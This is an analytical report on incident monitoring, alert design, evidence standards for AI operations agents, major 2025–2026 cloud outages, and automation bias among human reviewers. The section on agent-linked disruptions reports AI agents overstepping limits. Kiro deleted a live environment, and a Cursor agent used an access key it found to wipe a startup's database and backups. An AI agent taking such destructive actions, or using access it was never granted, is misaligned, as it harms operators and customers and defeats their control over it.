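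Ranganathan and colleagues give no full breakdown of why monitors missed 41 of their 156 incidents. They classify incidents mainly by what broke, which was the software that runs the models in 60% of cases, infrastructure in 20%, model configuration in 16% and operations in 4%. The six operations incidents include misconfigured alerts and slow detection on services with little traffic. If a service receives five requests an hour and every one fails, an alert that requires 50 errors an hour will never fire. The researchers recommend thresholds that adapt to traffic.

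### Badly designed alerts

A team that adds a monitor after every miss can end up with too many alerts. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Huawei Cloud in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*. They analysed more than 4 million alerts that 2,010 alert rules generated over two years.

To find faulty designs, the researchers looked at the 30% of rules whose alerts took longest to process, at hours in which one region produced more than 200 alerts, and at incident reports. Two experienced engineers judged each candidate, and a third joined them if they disagreed. The researchers identified six types of fault and asked 18 engineers how much each type hindered diagnosis.

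| Fault in the alerts | Example | Engineers who rated its impact as high |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading | A full disk stops a database from saving changes, and both raise alerts | 14 of 18 |
| Improper or outdated rule | A busy server raises an alert although users notice nothing | 13 |
| Unclear name | "Instance x is abnormal" | 11 |
| Misleading severity | A fault keeps its top rating after engineers add a backup | 8 |
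| Transient or toggling | An alert clears itself and returns, over and over | 7 |
| Repeating | One rule sends the same warning for hours | 7 |

During one morning's "alert storm", 200 rules produced 2,751 alerts in five hours. That is about 550 an hour, but the researchers estimate that a team can handle at most 200. About 30% of the alerts in each hour were the same warning, at the lowest severity level. Storms like this occurred every week or even every day, and 17 of the 18 engineers said they found the storms very tiring.

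Huawei's engineers group related alerts and write rules to block uninformative ones. They consider these measures effective, but someone has to update the rules when the services change, and Yang and colleagues note that outdated rules are hard to spot. A forgotten blocking rule could cause a missed detection. For example, an engineer might block a memory warning because the payment service's new cache always triggers it, and the same rule would hide a real leak.

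Only 4 of the 18 engineers found written procedures helpful overall, and all ten with more than three years' experience said they were of limited help. Diagnostic agents that follow such procedures exactly will still investigate poorly if the procedures are poor.

Yang and colleagues looked for troublesome alerts, so their study shows that these problems exist but not what share of the 4 million alerts had them. Because they started from alerts, they also couldn't measure how many system faults raised no alert.

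### What incident records leave out

These studies cannot include faults that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. In the AI inference data, automated monitoring detected 115 of 156 severe incidents (74%). If another 30 faults had gone unnoticed, the true share would be 62%. People can overlook wrong answers for a long time, though they rarely overlook a severe outage.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) offers some evidence of this from 36 publicly documented incidents in AI systems, of which it classes 19 (53%) as silent. Infrastructure failures were usually discovered within minutes or hours, while the slowest class of failure took months. The paper adds 14 invented cases and treats the resulting 52% as a sign of robustness, but invented cases can't confirm how often real failures are silent. The real incidents are also a selective sample, since they had all caused documented harm and someone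 had eventually discovered them.

*Failures and Fixes* (2020) found that incident reports didn't always specify whether detection was automated. When people detected a fault, they generally did so by accident or because a user complained. Engineers sometimes saw a sign of trouble in the logs and ignored it. In one incident, they "shrugged off" the signal as a passing problem that would fix itself.

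The studies also left out some incidents and repairs. The Teams study excluded about 35% of incidents because their postmortems were incomplete. If teams that write poor postmortems also have poor monitors, the study's results are too favourable. Ganatra and colleagues included only completed repairs, which favours problems that are easy to fix.

High agreement between labellers doesn't solve this. Ranganathan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers applied their categories consistently, but they all relied on the same records. If the original engineers misunderstood an incident, the labellers could agree on the wrong cause.

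The operators also mostly study themselves. Microsoft employees wrote both the study of monitoring repairs and the AI inference study, and one of the researchers on the Huawei study worked there. Outsiders can't easily check the results because companies treat incident data as confidential. Ranganathan and colleagues, for example, published only anonymised totals. These researchers published unflattering results, so there is no clear sign that they hid problems. But a company decides which services its researchers examine and what they may publish, and Microsoft sells the kind of automation that its researchers recommend.

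### Repairs need a comparison

In the AI inference study, engineers took no action except to keep watching in 75 of 156 incidents (48%), because the problem was temporary or the service recovered by itself. Evaluations of automated repair could therefore credit a tool with recoveries that would have happened without it.

Suppose a tool restarts the service in 100 similar incidents and 60 of them end soon afterwards. The tool appears to have a 60% success rate, but about 48 of those incidents would probably have ended anyway, so the restarts may have helped in only 12. Microsoft's figure of more than 35,000 incidents mitigated by its SRE Agent likewise doesn't separate out incidents that would have ended without it.

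Comparing results before and after a change is better than counting successes. After the AI inference team introduced measures to keep connections open during long requests, one customer's timeout error rate fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The researchers checked that no other repair or capacity expansion overlapped with the change. They describe the link as an association because the customer's workload might also have changed between the two months.

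A controlled comparison treats similar machines differently over the same period. This is especially important for evaluating tools that prevent failures, because once a tool has acted on its prediction that a computer will fail, nobody can observe whether that computer would have failed otherwise.

Narya, which predicts failures affecting virtual machines and acts to prevent them, has the strongest evidence. According to Zhao and colleagues, it chose from a limited set of preventive actions and automatically measured the results in the live system. Its evaluation included nine production experiments and a fifteen-month comparison. It is the only system they reviewed that has a controlled measurement of what happened to the service.

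Such trials take a long time because failures are rare. Imagine that a tool flags 2,000 computers as likely to fail. Engineers apply a new preventive action to a random half and the usual one to the rest, and the two groups suffer 80 and 100 interruptions. That looks like a 20% improvement. But if interruptions occur independently, chance alone typically produces a difference of about

√(80 + 100) ≈ 13

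The observed difference of 20 is only about one and a half times the typical chance difference, so it could easily be luck. With ten times as many computers and the same rates, the groups would have 800 and 1,000 interruptions. That difference of 200 would be nearly five times the typical chance difference of 42, so luck would be a poor explanation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of Narya's evidence to its narrow range of actions and safety conditions. Narya's results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that can run any command. Each new type of action needs its own trial, because an agent that is good at moving virtual machines off failing computers may be bad at changing database settings.

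### Evidence grades and the audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues' five evidence grades depend on how researchers tested a tool, not on how capable it is.

| Grade | Test | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None | The design is conceivable | A proposed architecture |
| E1 | Benchmark, including injected faults | How accurate the tool is compared with others | OpenRCA |
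| E2 | Replay of a company's past incidents | Accuracy on realistic cases, with hindsight | Root-cause suggestions for over 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | Deployment, shadow mode or a user study | People use the tool | SCELM, which assessed software changes for eleven months |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in a live system | Whether recovery improved, and with what side effects | Narya |

The step from E3 to E4 is easy to overlook. A vendor's report that hundreds of teams have used its agent for a year would still be E3, because it doesn't show whether the teams' outages got shorter, got longer or stayed the same.

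An evidence grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers tested. Microsoft's RCACopilot, for example, uses one component to collect diagnostic data and a language model to suggest the cause of an incident. Using the collector in a live system doesn't strengthen the evidence for the model's diagnoses if researchers tested the diagnoses only on past incidents. Similarly, researchers evaluated an agent called FLASH on 250 real incidents but gave it prepared results instead of live output from its tools.

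The audit covers 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only advise (L1 on the authority scale), six can investigate but not change anything (L2), and two can make repairs within set limits (L4). Of those two, STRATUS has only benchmark evidence and Nissist has a small user study. None of the 22 has E4 evidence. Twelve have some reported E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation.

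None of the 22 systems operates at L3, where a person approves each repair. AWS's agent handles repairs this way, as does Microsoft's SRE Agent in Review mode, so the audit provides no direct evidence about an arrangement that both companies sell. It also can't show how many companies already let agents make repairs, because it covers published research up to August 2026 and excludes products supported only by marketing claims.

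Zhao and colleagues observe that evidence gets weaker as automation is given more authority, because testing a repair in production exposes customers to the errors the test is meant to measure. They recommend starting with a repair that is frequent enough to provide cases to learn from, reversible so that mistakes do limited damage, and easy to check automatically.

### From replay to canary

A team can increase a tool's authority in steps, so that most of its mistakes come to light before they can affect customers.

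| Step | What the tool does | What the team can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Analyses past incidents | Whether it finds the known causes | How it copes with a live incident |
| Sandbox | Repairs faults in a separate test system | Whether its repairs and rollbacks work | Whether real faults behave the same way |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live incidents without changing anything | How accurate it is under current conditions | Whether its repairs would have worked |
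| Canary | Makes reversible repairs in a small part of the live system | Whether the service recovers, and at what cost | Rare harms, and effects at full scale |

Zhao and colleagues' rule limits what a team should claim for a tool to the highest step the tool has completed. Li and colleagues' self-repairing agent, for example, has reached the sandbox. After each incident, including those that only a human operator noticed, the agent writes instructions for future repairs and a detector for that type of fault. On 11 open-source applications, this reduced the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. Running the agent on a live system would also show whether real faults recur in a recognisable form, and whether years of added detectors would cause the kind of alert storm seen at Huawei.

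In shadow mode, the team should record the tool's diagnosis before the engineers see it. Engineers who read it before making their own diagnosis may agree only because they followed its suggestion. The team also can't use shadow mode to score a repair that nobody makes. If the tool proposes restarting the payment service and the engineer rolls back the release instead, the team can compare the two diagnoses but can't observe what a restart would have done.

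The number of incidents matters more than the number of weeks. Microsoft's suggested trial period for the SRE Agent is two to four weeks. A team with five incidents a week would see 20 proposals in four weeks. Suppose all 20 are right. If the agent's true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be

(1 − p)^20

This probability is still about 5% when p is 14%. A perfect month is therefore consistent with an agent that gets one repair in seven wrong. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the team would need about 300 correct proposals in a row, which would take more than a year. A company with 100 similar incidents a week could collect that many in three weeks.

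A canary finally tests the repair itself. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as recovery, because a command can run without error and still not fix the service. The team also needs a comparison group, because some incidents will resolve on their own.

Passing these steps once is not enough, because the system, the tool's permissions and the underlying model all change. Zhao and colleagues suggest returning a tool to shadow mode if it attempts more unsupported actions or the available telemetry changes. They also recommend replaying representative incidents after each model update.

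Some harms appear only when a tool acts on many machines at once. Restarting 1% of a company's servers barely affects the database they share, but restarting them all together empties every cache, which can cause a metastable failure.

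## What outage reports show

Operators of large online services usually publish a report after a serious outage, giving the trigger, a timeline, the repairs engineers tried and the changes they plan. These reports are the main public evidence of what happens when automation acts on thousands of live machines at once, conditions that benchmarks and small canary deployments can't reproduce.

The six main cases come from 2025 and 2026. At the Australian phone company Optus, at Google Cloud and at the internet company Cloudflare, monitoring raised no alert, failed along with the service, or misled the engineers. At Microsoft and twice at AWS, automation caused or spread the fault. Only one case, the AWS disruption of December 2025, involved an AI agent making changes. The others involved conventional automation, such as scripts, fixed rules and health checks, and provide little evidence about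 how accurate AI diagnosis is.

### Optus: a national average hid the failure

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus began upgrading a firewall. For most of the next 14 hours, many people in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory could not reach the emergency number, 000. An independent review for Optus's board, led by Kerry Schott, found that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. Authorities linked at least two deaths to the outage. A planning mistake triggered it. Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, instructions that didn't divert calls away from the equipment before work started.

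Ordinary calls still connected, and Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said national call volumes had looked normal. The checks after the upgrade missed a rise in failed calls. If five million ordinary calls went through in those 14 hours, losing 455 emergency calls would have lowered the total by less than 0.01%, which no workable threshold could detect. A separate metric for emergency calls in the affected states would have shown a failure rate of 75%.

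The phones' own fallback probably missed the outage in a similar way. A phone can place an emergency call over a rival network when its own is unavailable, but Optus's towers were still transmitting, so many phones would have treated the network as working, which would make this a gray failure.

Several customers phoned Optus's call centre to report the problem, but staff did not escalate their calls. The company did not realise how large the failure was until early afternoon. It later required staff to escalate such reports and monitored emergency calls more closely. Machine learning played no part in the failure, and a more sophisticated detector using the same national totals would probably have missed it too.

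### Google Cloud: customers lost their monitors

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began when Service Control crashed, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google had added a quota check to the program. The check had an emergency off switch, but it had no code to handle blank fields and no feature flag, a setting that would have let Google activate it gradually. The staged release did not expose the flaw because only a certain kind of policy could trigger the new code. When such a policy was added two weeks later with blank fields, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

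Google's own engineers had enough information to begin investigating within two minutes and identify the cause within ten. They had disabled the faulty check everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but a large one in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because its copies of Service Control all queried the same database as they restarted and overloaded it.

Customers knew much less because Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, which delayed the first notice until almost an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it along with their services, which is a common-mode failure.

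Google promised to let requests through when the quota check fails, to spread global data changes out over time, and to make restarting programs wait for random intervals. It also promised to keep its monitoring and customer notices running when the cloud is down. The automation in this outage was ordinary data replication and used no machine learning.

### Cloudflare: a fault that resembled an attack

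Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query built a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The duplicates doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles web traffic, and that software crashed.

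Accurate monitoring data led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect a very large attack, when the cause was a faulty configuration file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and only part of the database had received the permissions change. Some files were therefore good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. A faulty configuration file doesn't normally cause that pattern, but an attacker sending waves of traffic might. Cloudflare's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, also happened to go down at the same time.

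An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, about ten minutes after the first errors. Engineers stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30, so diagnosis and repair took nearly all of the three hours. The permissions change had gone out at 11:05, shortly before the errors began, and a search of recent changes might have found the cause sooner. But a company of Cloudflare's size makes many changes in any quarter of an hour, and this one is obvious mainly in hindsight.

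The debugging tools automatically attached extra information to each error, and with so many errors this used enough processor capacity to slow the responses that still worked. Cloudflare said it would limit the resources that error reports can consume, add more emergency off switches, and check its own generated files as strictly as it checks customers' input. The file fed a machine-learning model, but a fault in the conventional software around the model caused the outage, not a wrong judgement by the model.

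### Microsoft 365: redistributing load onto a hidden defect

The outage of 12 November 2026 is the clearest example of a routine recovery measure spreading a fault. The outage left most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, without email for much of a day and disrupted many other products, including Teams, SharePoint and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026, final version of 20 November) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows. The defect affected a configuration that Exchange Online uses on its network gateways, the servers that customers' connections pass through. Microsoft had introduced it in July with a fix for an earlier problem. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks under the company's safe-deployment process, then ran for more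 than three months without visible harm.

The defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. More processor cores allow more tasks to compete, so the newest machines were the most vulnerable. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer cores. The slow rollout couldn't make up for this, because a canary release reveals a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the trial.

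On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that Exchange Online uses, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits for servers without the defect.

Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs. About 15 hours before the main outage, Teams traffic switched from one to the other as an automatic recovery from a problem with the first. Using two designs normally protects against a shared defect, but this switch moved more load towards the defect. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Exchange Online can't make the same switch in the other direction "for scale reasons".

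When the first gateway servers stopped responding, the traffic management system did what it was designed to do and sent their traffic to healthy servers. Those servers had the same defect and now carried more load, so they also froze. With nearly 14% of capacity already missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 1.16

Once 80% of servers were unresponsive, each remaining server would have had to handle five times its usual load if the total load stayed the same. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate units to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others, but a further fault, which the preliminary report did not explain, allowed it to spread.

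The times below are in UTC, converted where necessary from Information Age's Australian times.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams moves to the Exchange Online gateways, and isolated servers later begin to fail |
| 16:20 | Widespread impact begins, and engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of gateway servers stop responding |
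| By 19:20 | Engineers establish that lost servers, not extra traffic, explain the high load |
| By 22:00 | Restarts, bypasses and changes to some servers have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing corrected code in batches |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | Microsoft records the end of the impact |

The alert for widespread failure arrived promptly, but engineers took about three hours to understand it, because high load on a server looks much the same whether customers are sending more requests or other servers have stopped handling their share. The engineers took another 12 hours to begin the repair that worked and almost nine more to complete the recovery. A faster alert at 16:20 would have saved almost no time. Investigating the isolated failures earlier might have saved more, since there were up to 15 hours to find them, though a few unresponsive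 servers in a worldwide network would not have looked like the start of a global outage.

Several repairs failed because waiting traffic overwhelmed each restarted server as soon as it returned, the same problem that makes metastable failures hard to end. Microsoft also acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. The usual tools for undoing a release didn't help quickly because the faulty change was months old. Engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the Windows code's earlier behaviour, and they brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia-Pacific and then Europe.

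The outage also weakened some tools that protect customers. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Neowin that a feature for removing already delivered malicious emails was delayed because it couldn't get up-to-date threat information. Some users who clicked a protected link may have seen an option to skip verification. Companies could therefore have had less protection when their staff were most likely to click on anything that promised to restore their email.

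In the November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began. The company plans to improve automated notices by the end of 2026. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the planned changes run into 2027 and some have no date. Microsoft's explanation of the failure involves no machine learning. The traffic management followed a rule that works when servers fail independently, but a shared defect made them fail together.

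### AWS: deleted addresses and unreliable health checks

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 also began with conventional automation, but in this case the automation itself was defective. The outage affected AWS's largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia, and disrupted thousands of businesses that depend on them.

The first failure was in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. One AWS program wrote plans listing the right addresses, and a second program applied them. AWS ran several copies of the second program so that the work could continue if one failed.

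One copy of the automation fell unusually far behind and was still working through an old plan when another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan, as it was supposed to, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation couldn't correct the empty record this left, so engineers had to restore it by hand, which took about two and a half hours.

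Recovery caused further problems. The system that manages AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of its physical servers while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them, and work queued faster than the system could complete it. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system.

Automatic health checks then began to remove working capacity. AWS was starting new virtual machines before their network settings had reached them, so machines with nothing wrong with them failed their checks. The checks alternately passed and failed, so load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, repeatedly removed capacity and restored it. The checking system also became overloaded, which delayed its results and triggered more removals. At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers switched off this automatic failover, and the working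 capacity came back into use.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also planned a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. With such a limit, a tool can remove one server that fails its checks but must stop when most servers fail them, because the checks are then at least as likely to be faulty as all those servers.

### Other automation failures in 2026

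Smaller cases from 2026 had similar causes. In February, a cleanup job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address block that customers had brought to its network. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the job withdrew about 1,100 of them, roughly a quarter, before engineers stopped it. The outage lasted six hours, and customers found it hard to diagnose because they might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. Cloudflare promised to improve monitoring for unusually widespread changes.

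PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug* describes a similar failure at Microsoft, in which a bug in automated network maintenance withdrew routes from far more devices than the planned change covered. PGH Networks is an IT services company reporting second-hand, so its account is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own report would be.

As with the gateways, spare capacity in a data centre's physical equipment is of limited use when the mechanism for switching to it fails. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's London data centres, and power did not return promptly. Google blamed a misconfigured industrial controller, which hadn't verified both that the voltage was low and that the circuit breaker was in the expected position. Haranas reports that services were disrupted for about six hours.

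### Disruptions linked to AI agents

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing AWS employees, that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour disruption at AWS in December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. The disruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

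Amazon disputed the explanation. It called the cause "user error, not AI error", saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon later introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

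The two accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent then decided to do it. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate to do that to a service in use. On the authority scale used earlier, the agent had the freedom of L4 without the limits that should come with it, since deleting an environment is not a pre-approved, reversible repair. Without a detailed public report, outsiders can't tell what Kiro was trying to fix or what the engineer expected it to do.

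In a better-known case from April 2026, the AI coding tool Cursor erased a startup's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and adds that the agent found an access key while scanning code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. The details need some caution, since Mallett's article describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. But if Smith is right about the key, what the agent could do depended on every password and key it could find, not only on the permissions its owners had meant to give it.

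*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Researchers can't use the count to calculate a failure rate for agents that run IT operations, because it covers agents of all kinds and doesn't show how many tasks they completed without damage.

As of early December 2026, no large cloud provider appears to have published a report blaming an operations agent for a major outage. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because many customers still require approval for each repair, and a provider may describe an agent's mistake as a permissions problem, as Amazon did.

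Engineers disagree about what will happen as agents gain authority. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, that agents should respond to every alert first and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein compares this to running a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and he expects strange failures. He doesn't measure how often they would occur, but the AWS case supports part of his prediction. Two fairly simple programs, each following its rules, deleted the addresses of a major database because nobody had anticipated one particular order of events. An agent that chooses its own steps can produce many more unanticipated sequences.

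### The cases compared

| Outage | Trigger | What monitoring showed | What automation did | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy | Engineers saw the crashes, but some customers lost their monitors | Copied the policy worldwide in seconds | None |
| Optus, September 2025 | Wrong instructions for an upgrade | National call volumes looked normal | Many phones probably stayed on the failing network | None |
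| AWS, October 2025 | Two programs acting in an unexpected order | Health checks failed on working machines | Deleted addresses, then removed working capacity | None |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Duplicate rows in a generated file | Errors came and went, as in an attack | Distributed a new file every five minutes | The file fed a machine-learning model, but the model did not cause the fault |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deletion of a live environment | Not made public | Deleted the environment to rebuild it | Kiro agent, though Amazon blames permissions |
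| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect under high load | High load resembled extra demand | Moved traffic onto servers with the same defect | None |

Google's engineers intervened quickly and had a switch ready to disable the faulty code. Microsoft's engineers had no quick way to reverse a change from July. The difference suggests that a team should keep a way to disable each important feature for as long as it is in use, not just during its release.

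Missing data also contributed to outages. Google's software crashed on blank fields, Cloudflare's cleanup job treated an empty value as "everything", and AWS's clean-up left an empty address record that the automation couldn't repair. Simple checks could have caught these faults. For example, software could have required a person to confirm any change that removed all the addresses of a major service or a quarter of customers' address blocks.

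### Whether automation is to blame

Operators don't publish a report each time a load balancer moves traffic away from a broken server, so these cases can't show that automatic recovery does more harm than good. In a large cloud, equipment fails every day, and customers rarely notice because software replaces it.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose that, without automatic failover, each server fault would cut off 1% of customers for 20 minutes while an engineer responded. That averages 0.2 minutes per customer, so with 10,000 faults a year, each customer would lose an average of 2,000 minutes. Now suppose that automatic failover handles all of these faults perfectly but once a year causes a 24-hour outage for everyone. Each customer would lose 1,440 minutes, which is still 560 fewer a year than without automation.

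With 5,000 faults a year, the manual approach would cause 1,000 minutes of downtime, 440 fewer than automation. These numbers are invented, and real operators rarely publish the figures needed to replace them. The average also doesn't account for how many customers lose service at once. When only a few do, a hospital can often use another system or borrow help, but this is much harder if every hospital loses its email at the same time. A company might therefore accept somewhat more total downtime to avoid a worldwide outage.

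In the Microsoft outage, the automation followed a reasonable instruction, but its speed was part of the problem. An engineer who saw a few gateway servers freeze would probably have redirected their traffic too, because that is the usual response. Redirecting it manually would have spread the fault more slowly and left more time to notice that each redirection was followed by another failure.

Operators generally respond by improving the automation rather than removing it. After an Azure outage in January 2026, Microsoft promised better alerts for the affected equipment and better automated recovery, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. AWS switched off its DNS automation, but only until it had corrected the defect. Improving the automation is probably right for services too large to run by hand, provided the operator also limits how much the software can change before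 a person checks it.

Such limits can also fail, as Microsoft's regional barriers did when they didn't contain this kind of cascade. An operator can test a barrier by overloading one region under controlled conditions and checking that neighbouring regions stay healthy. Months without a problem don't show that an untested limit works, since the July update had also run for months without one.

### What post-incident reports leave out

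Early reports can be wrong. In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft blamed the missing gateway capacity on an unrelated issue from the previous day, but in its final report five days later it blamed planned maintenance. Haranas's article of 3 December still gave the earlier explanation. After the preliminary report, Office Watch assured readers that no email had been lost. But in the final report, Microsoft acknowledged that some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days had expired, and that their senders had received non-delivery notices.

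The reported length of an outage depends on who measures it and which end point they use. Microsoft's official figure for this Exchange Online outage is 23 hours and 50 minutes. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) says he noticed email returning to his own organisation after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft declared the incident resolved almost 36 hours after it began, once it had cleared the backlog and finished extra monitoring. A company comparing recovery times across providers could get a different ranking by choosing a different end point.

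Naming a single "root cause" can also draw attention away from other weaknesses. Microsoft's final report focuses on the defect and treats reduced capacity and high load as normal conditions. Yet according to Microsoft's notice *TM1314397* (2026), higher processor use combined with capacity reduced by planned maintenance had already disrupted Teams in the Asia-Pacific region for almost seven hours in May 2026, two months before the defective update. That fault affected a different part of the system, so it doesn't contradict the explanation for November, but it suggests that Microsoft should examine how it schedules maintenance as well as how it tests Windows.

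The operator decides what to publish, and it has lawyers, customers seeking compensation and competitors to consider. Optus is unusual among these cases because an outsider led its review, although its own board commissioned it. The Kiro disruption became widely known through a newspaper, and Amazon responded with a short rebuttal that didn't include a full timeline. Companies that sell an AI agent also have a commercial reason to play down its role. That role would be easier to judge if reports routinely stated whether a person, a script or an AI agent made each change, and who had approved it.

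Finally, a report written after an outage makes the important signals look clearer than they were. Readers of Microsoft's timeline know that the isolated server failures mattered, but the engineers on duty presumably saw them among many other faults that came to nothing. To judge whether the engineers should have acted, a reader would need to see all the alerts from that day, including those they had good reason to ignore.

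## Research on the people who review alerts

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing when an alert, a diagnosis or a proposed repair is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some of these errors, but they do much worse when a tool has already reported that nothing is wrong or when errors are rare. Few researchers have given on-call engineers wrong advice and measured what happened, so most of the evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks.

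### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. In her view, automation makes both jobs harder.

Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so designers add an alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, but an operator who has seen it work for months won't be checking it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

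A company may install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The description fits checking a detector that scores 10,000 metrics a minute, but it is too pessimistic about checking diagnoses. If an agent attributes a memory leak to a particular release, an engineer can check the memory graph in a few minutes without repeating the agent's search.

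Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced plant operators make a change in a few smooth steps, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves. An experienced operator who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but an on-call engineer woken by an alert has no such preparation.

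Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their staff had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Engineers who join a team after an agent has taken over most diagnosis could lack diagnostic skills for the same reason. Neither Bainbridge nor the studies of IT operations below measured how fast such skills decline.

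### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. An engineer who is also answering customers and joining an emergency call is therefore more at risk than one watching a single screen.

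Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated judgement, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the two kinds of error this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as an agent's mistaken claim that the checkout service caused the payment outage. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool raised no alert. Lost skill is a separate problem, since an engineer can rightly distrust a diagnosis but be unable to produce a better one.

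*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how security analysts respond to right and wrong AI verdicts. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. He asked 167 analysts to each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The remaining 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but didn't know an agent was involved.

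The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's set: one attack that the agent cleared and one harmless email that it flagged. The table compares how often analysts misjudged each type of email.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 35% | 14% |
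| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

When analysts were wrongly told that an email was safe, the share who missed the attack nearly tripled. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts without checking them. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the experiment can't rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points.

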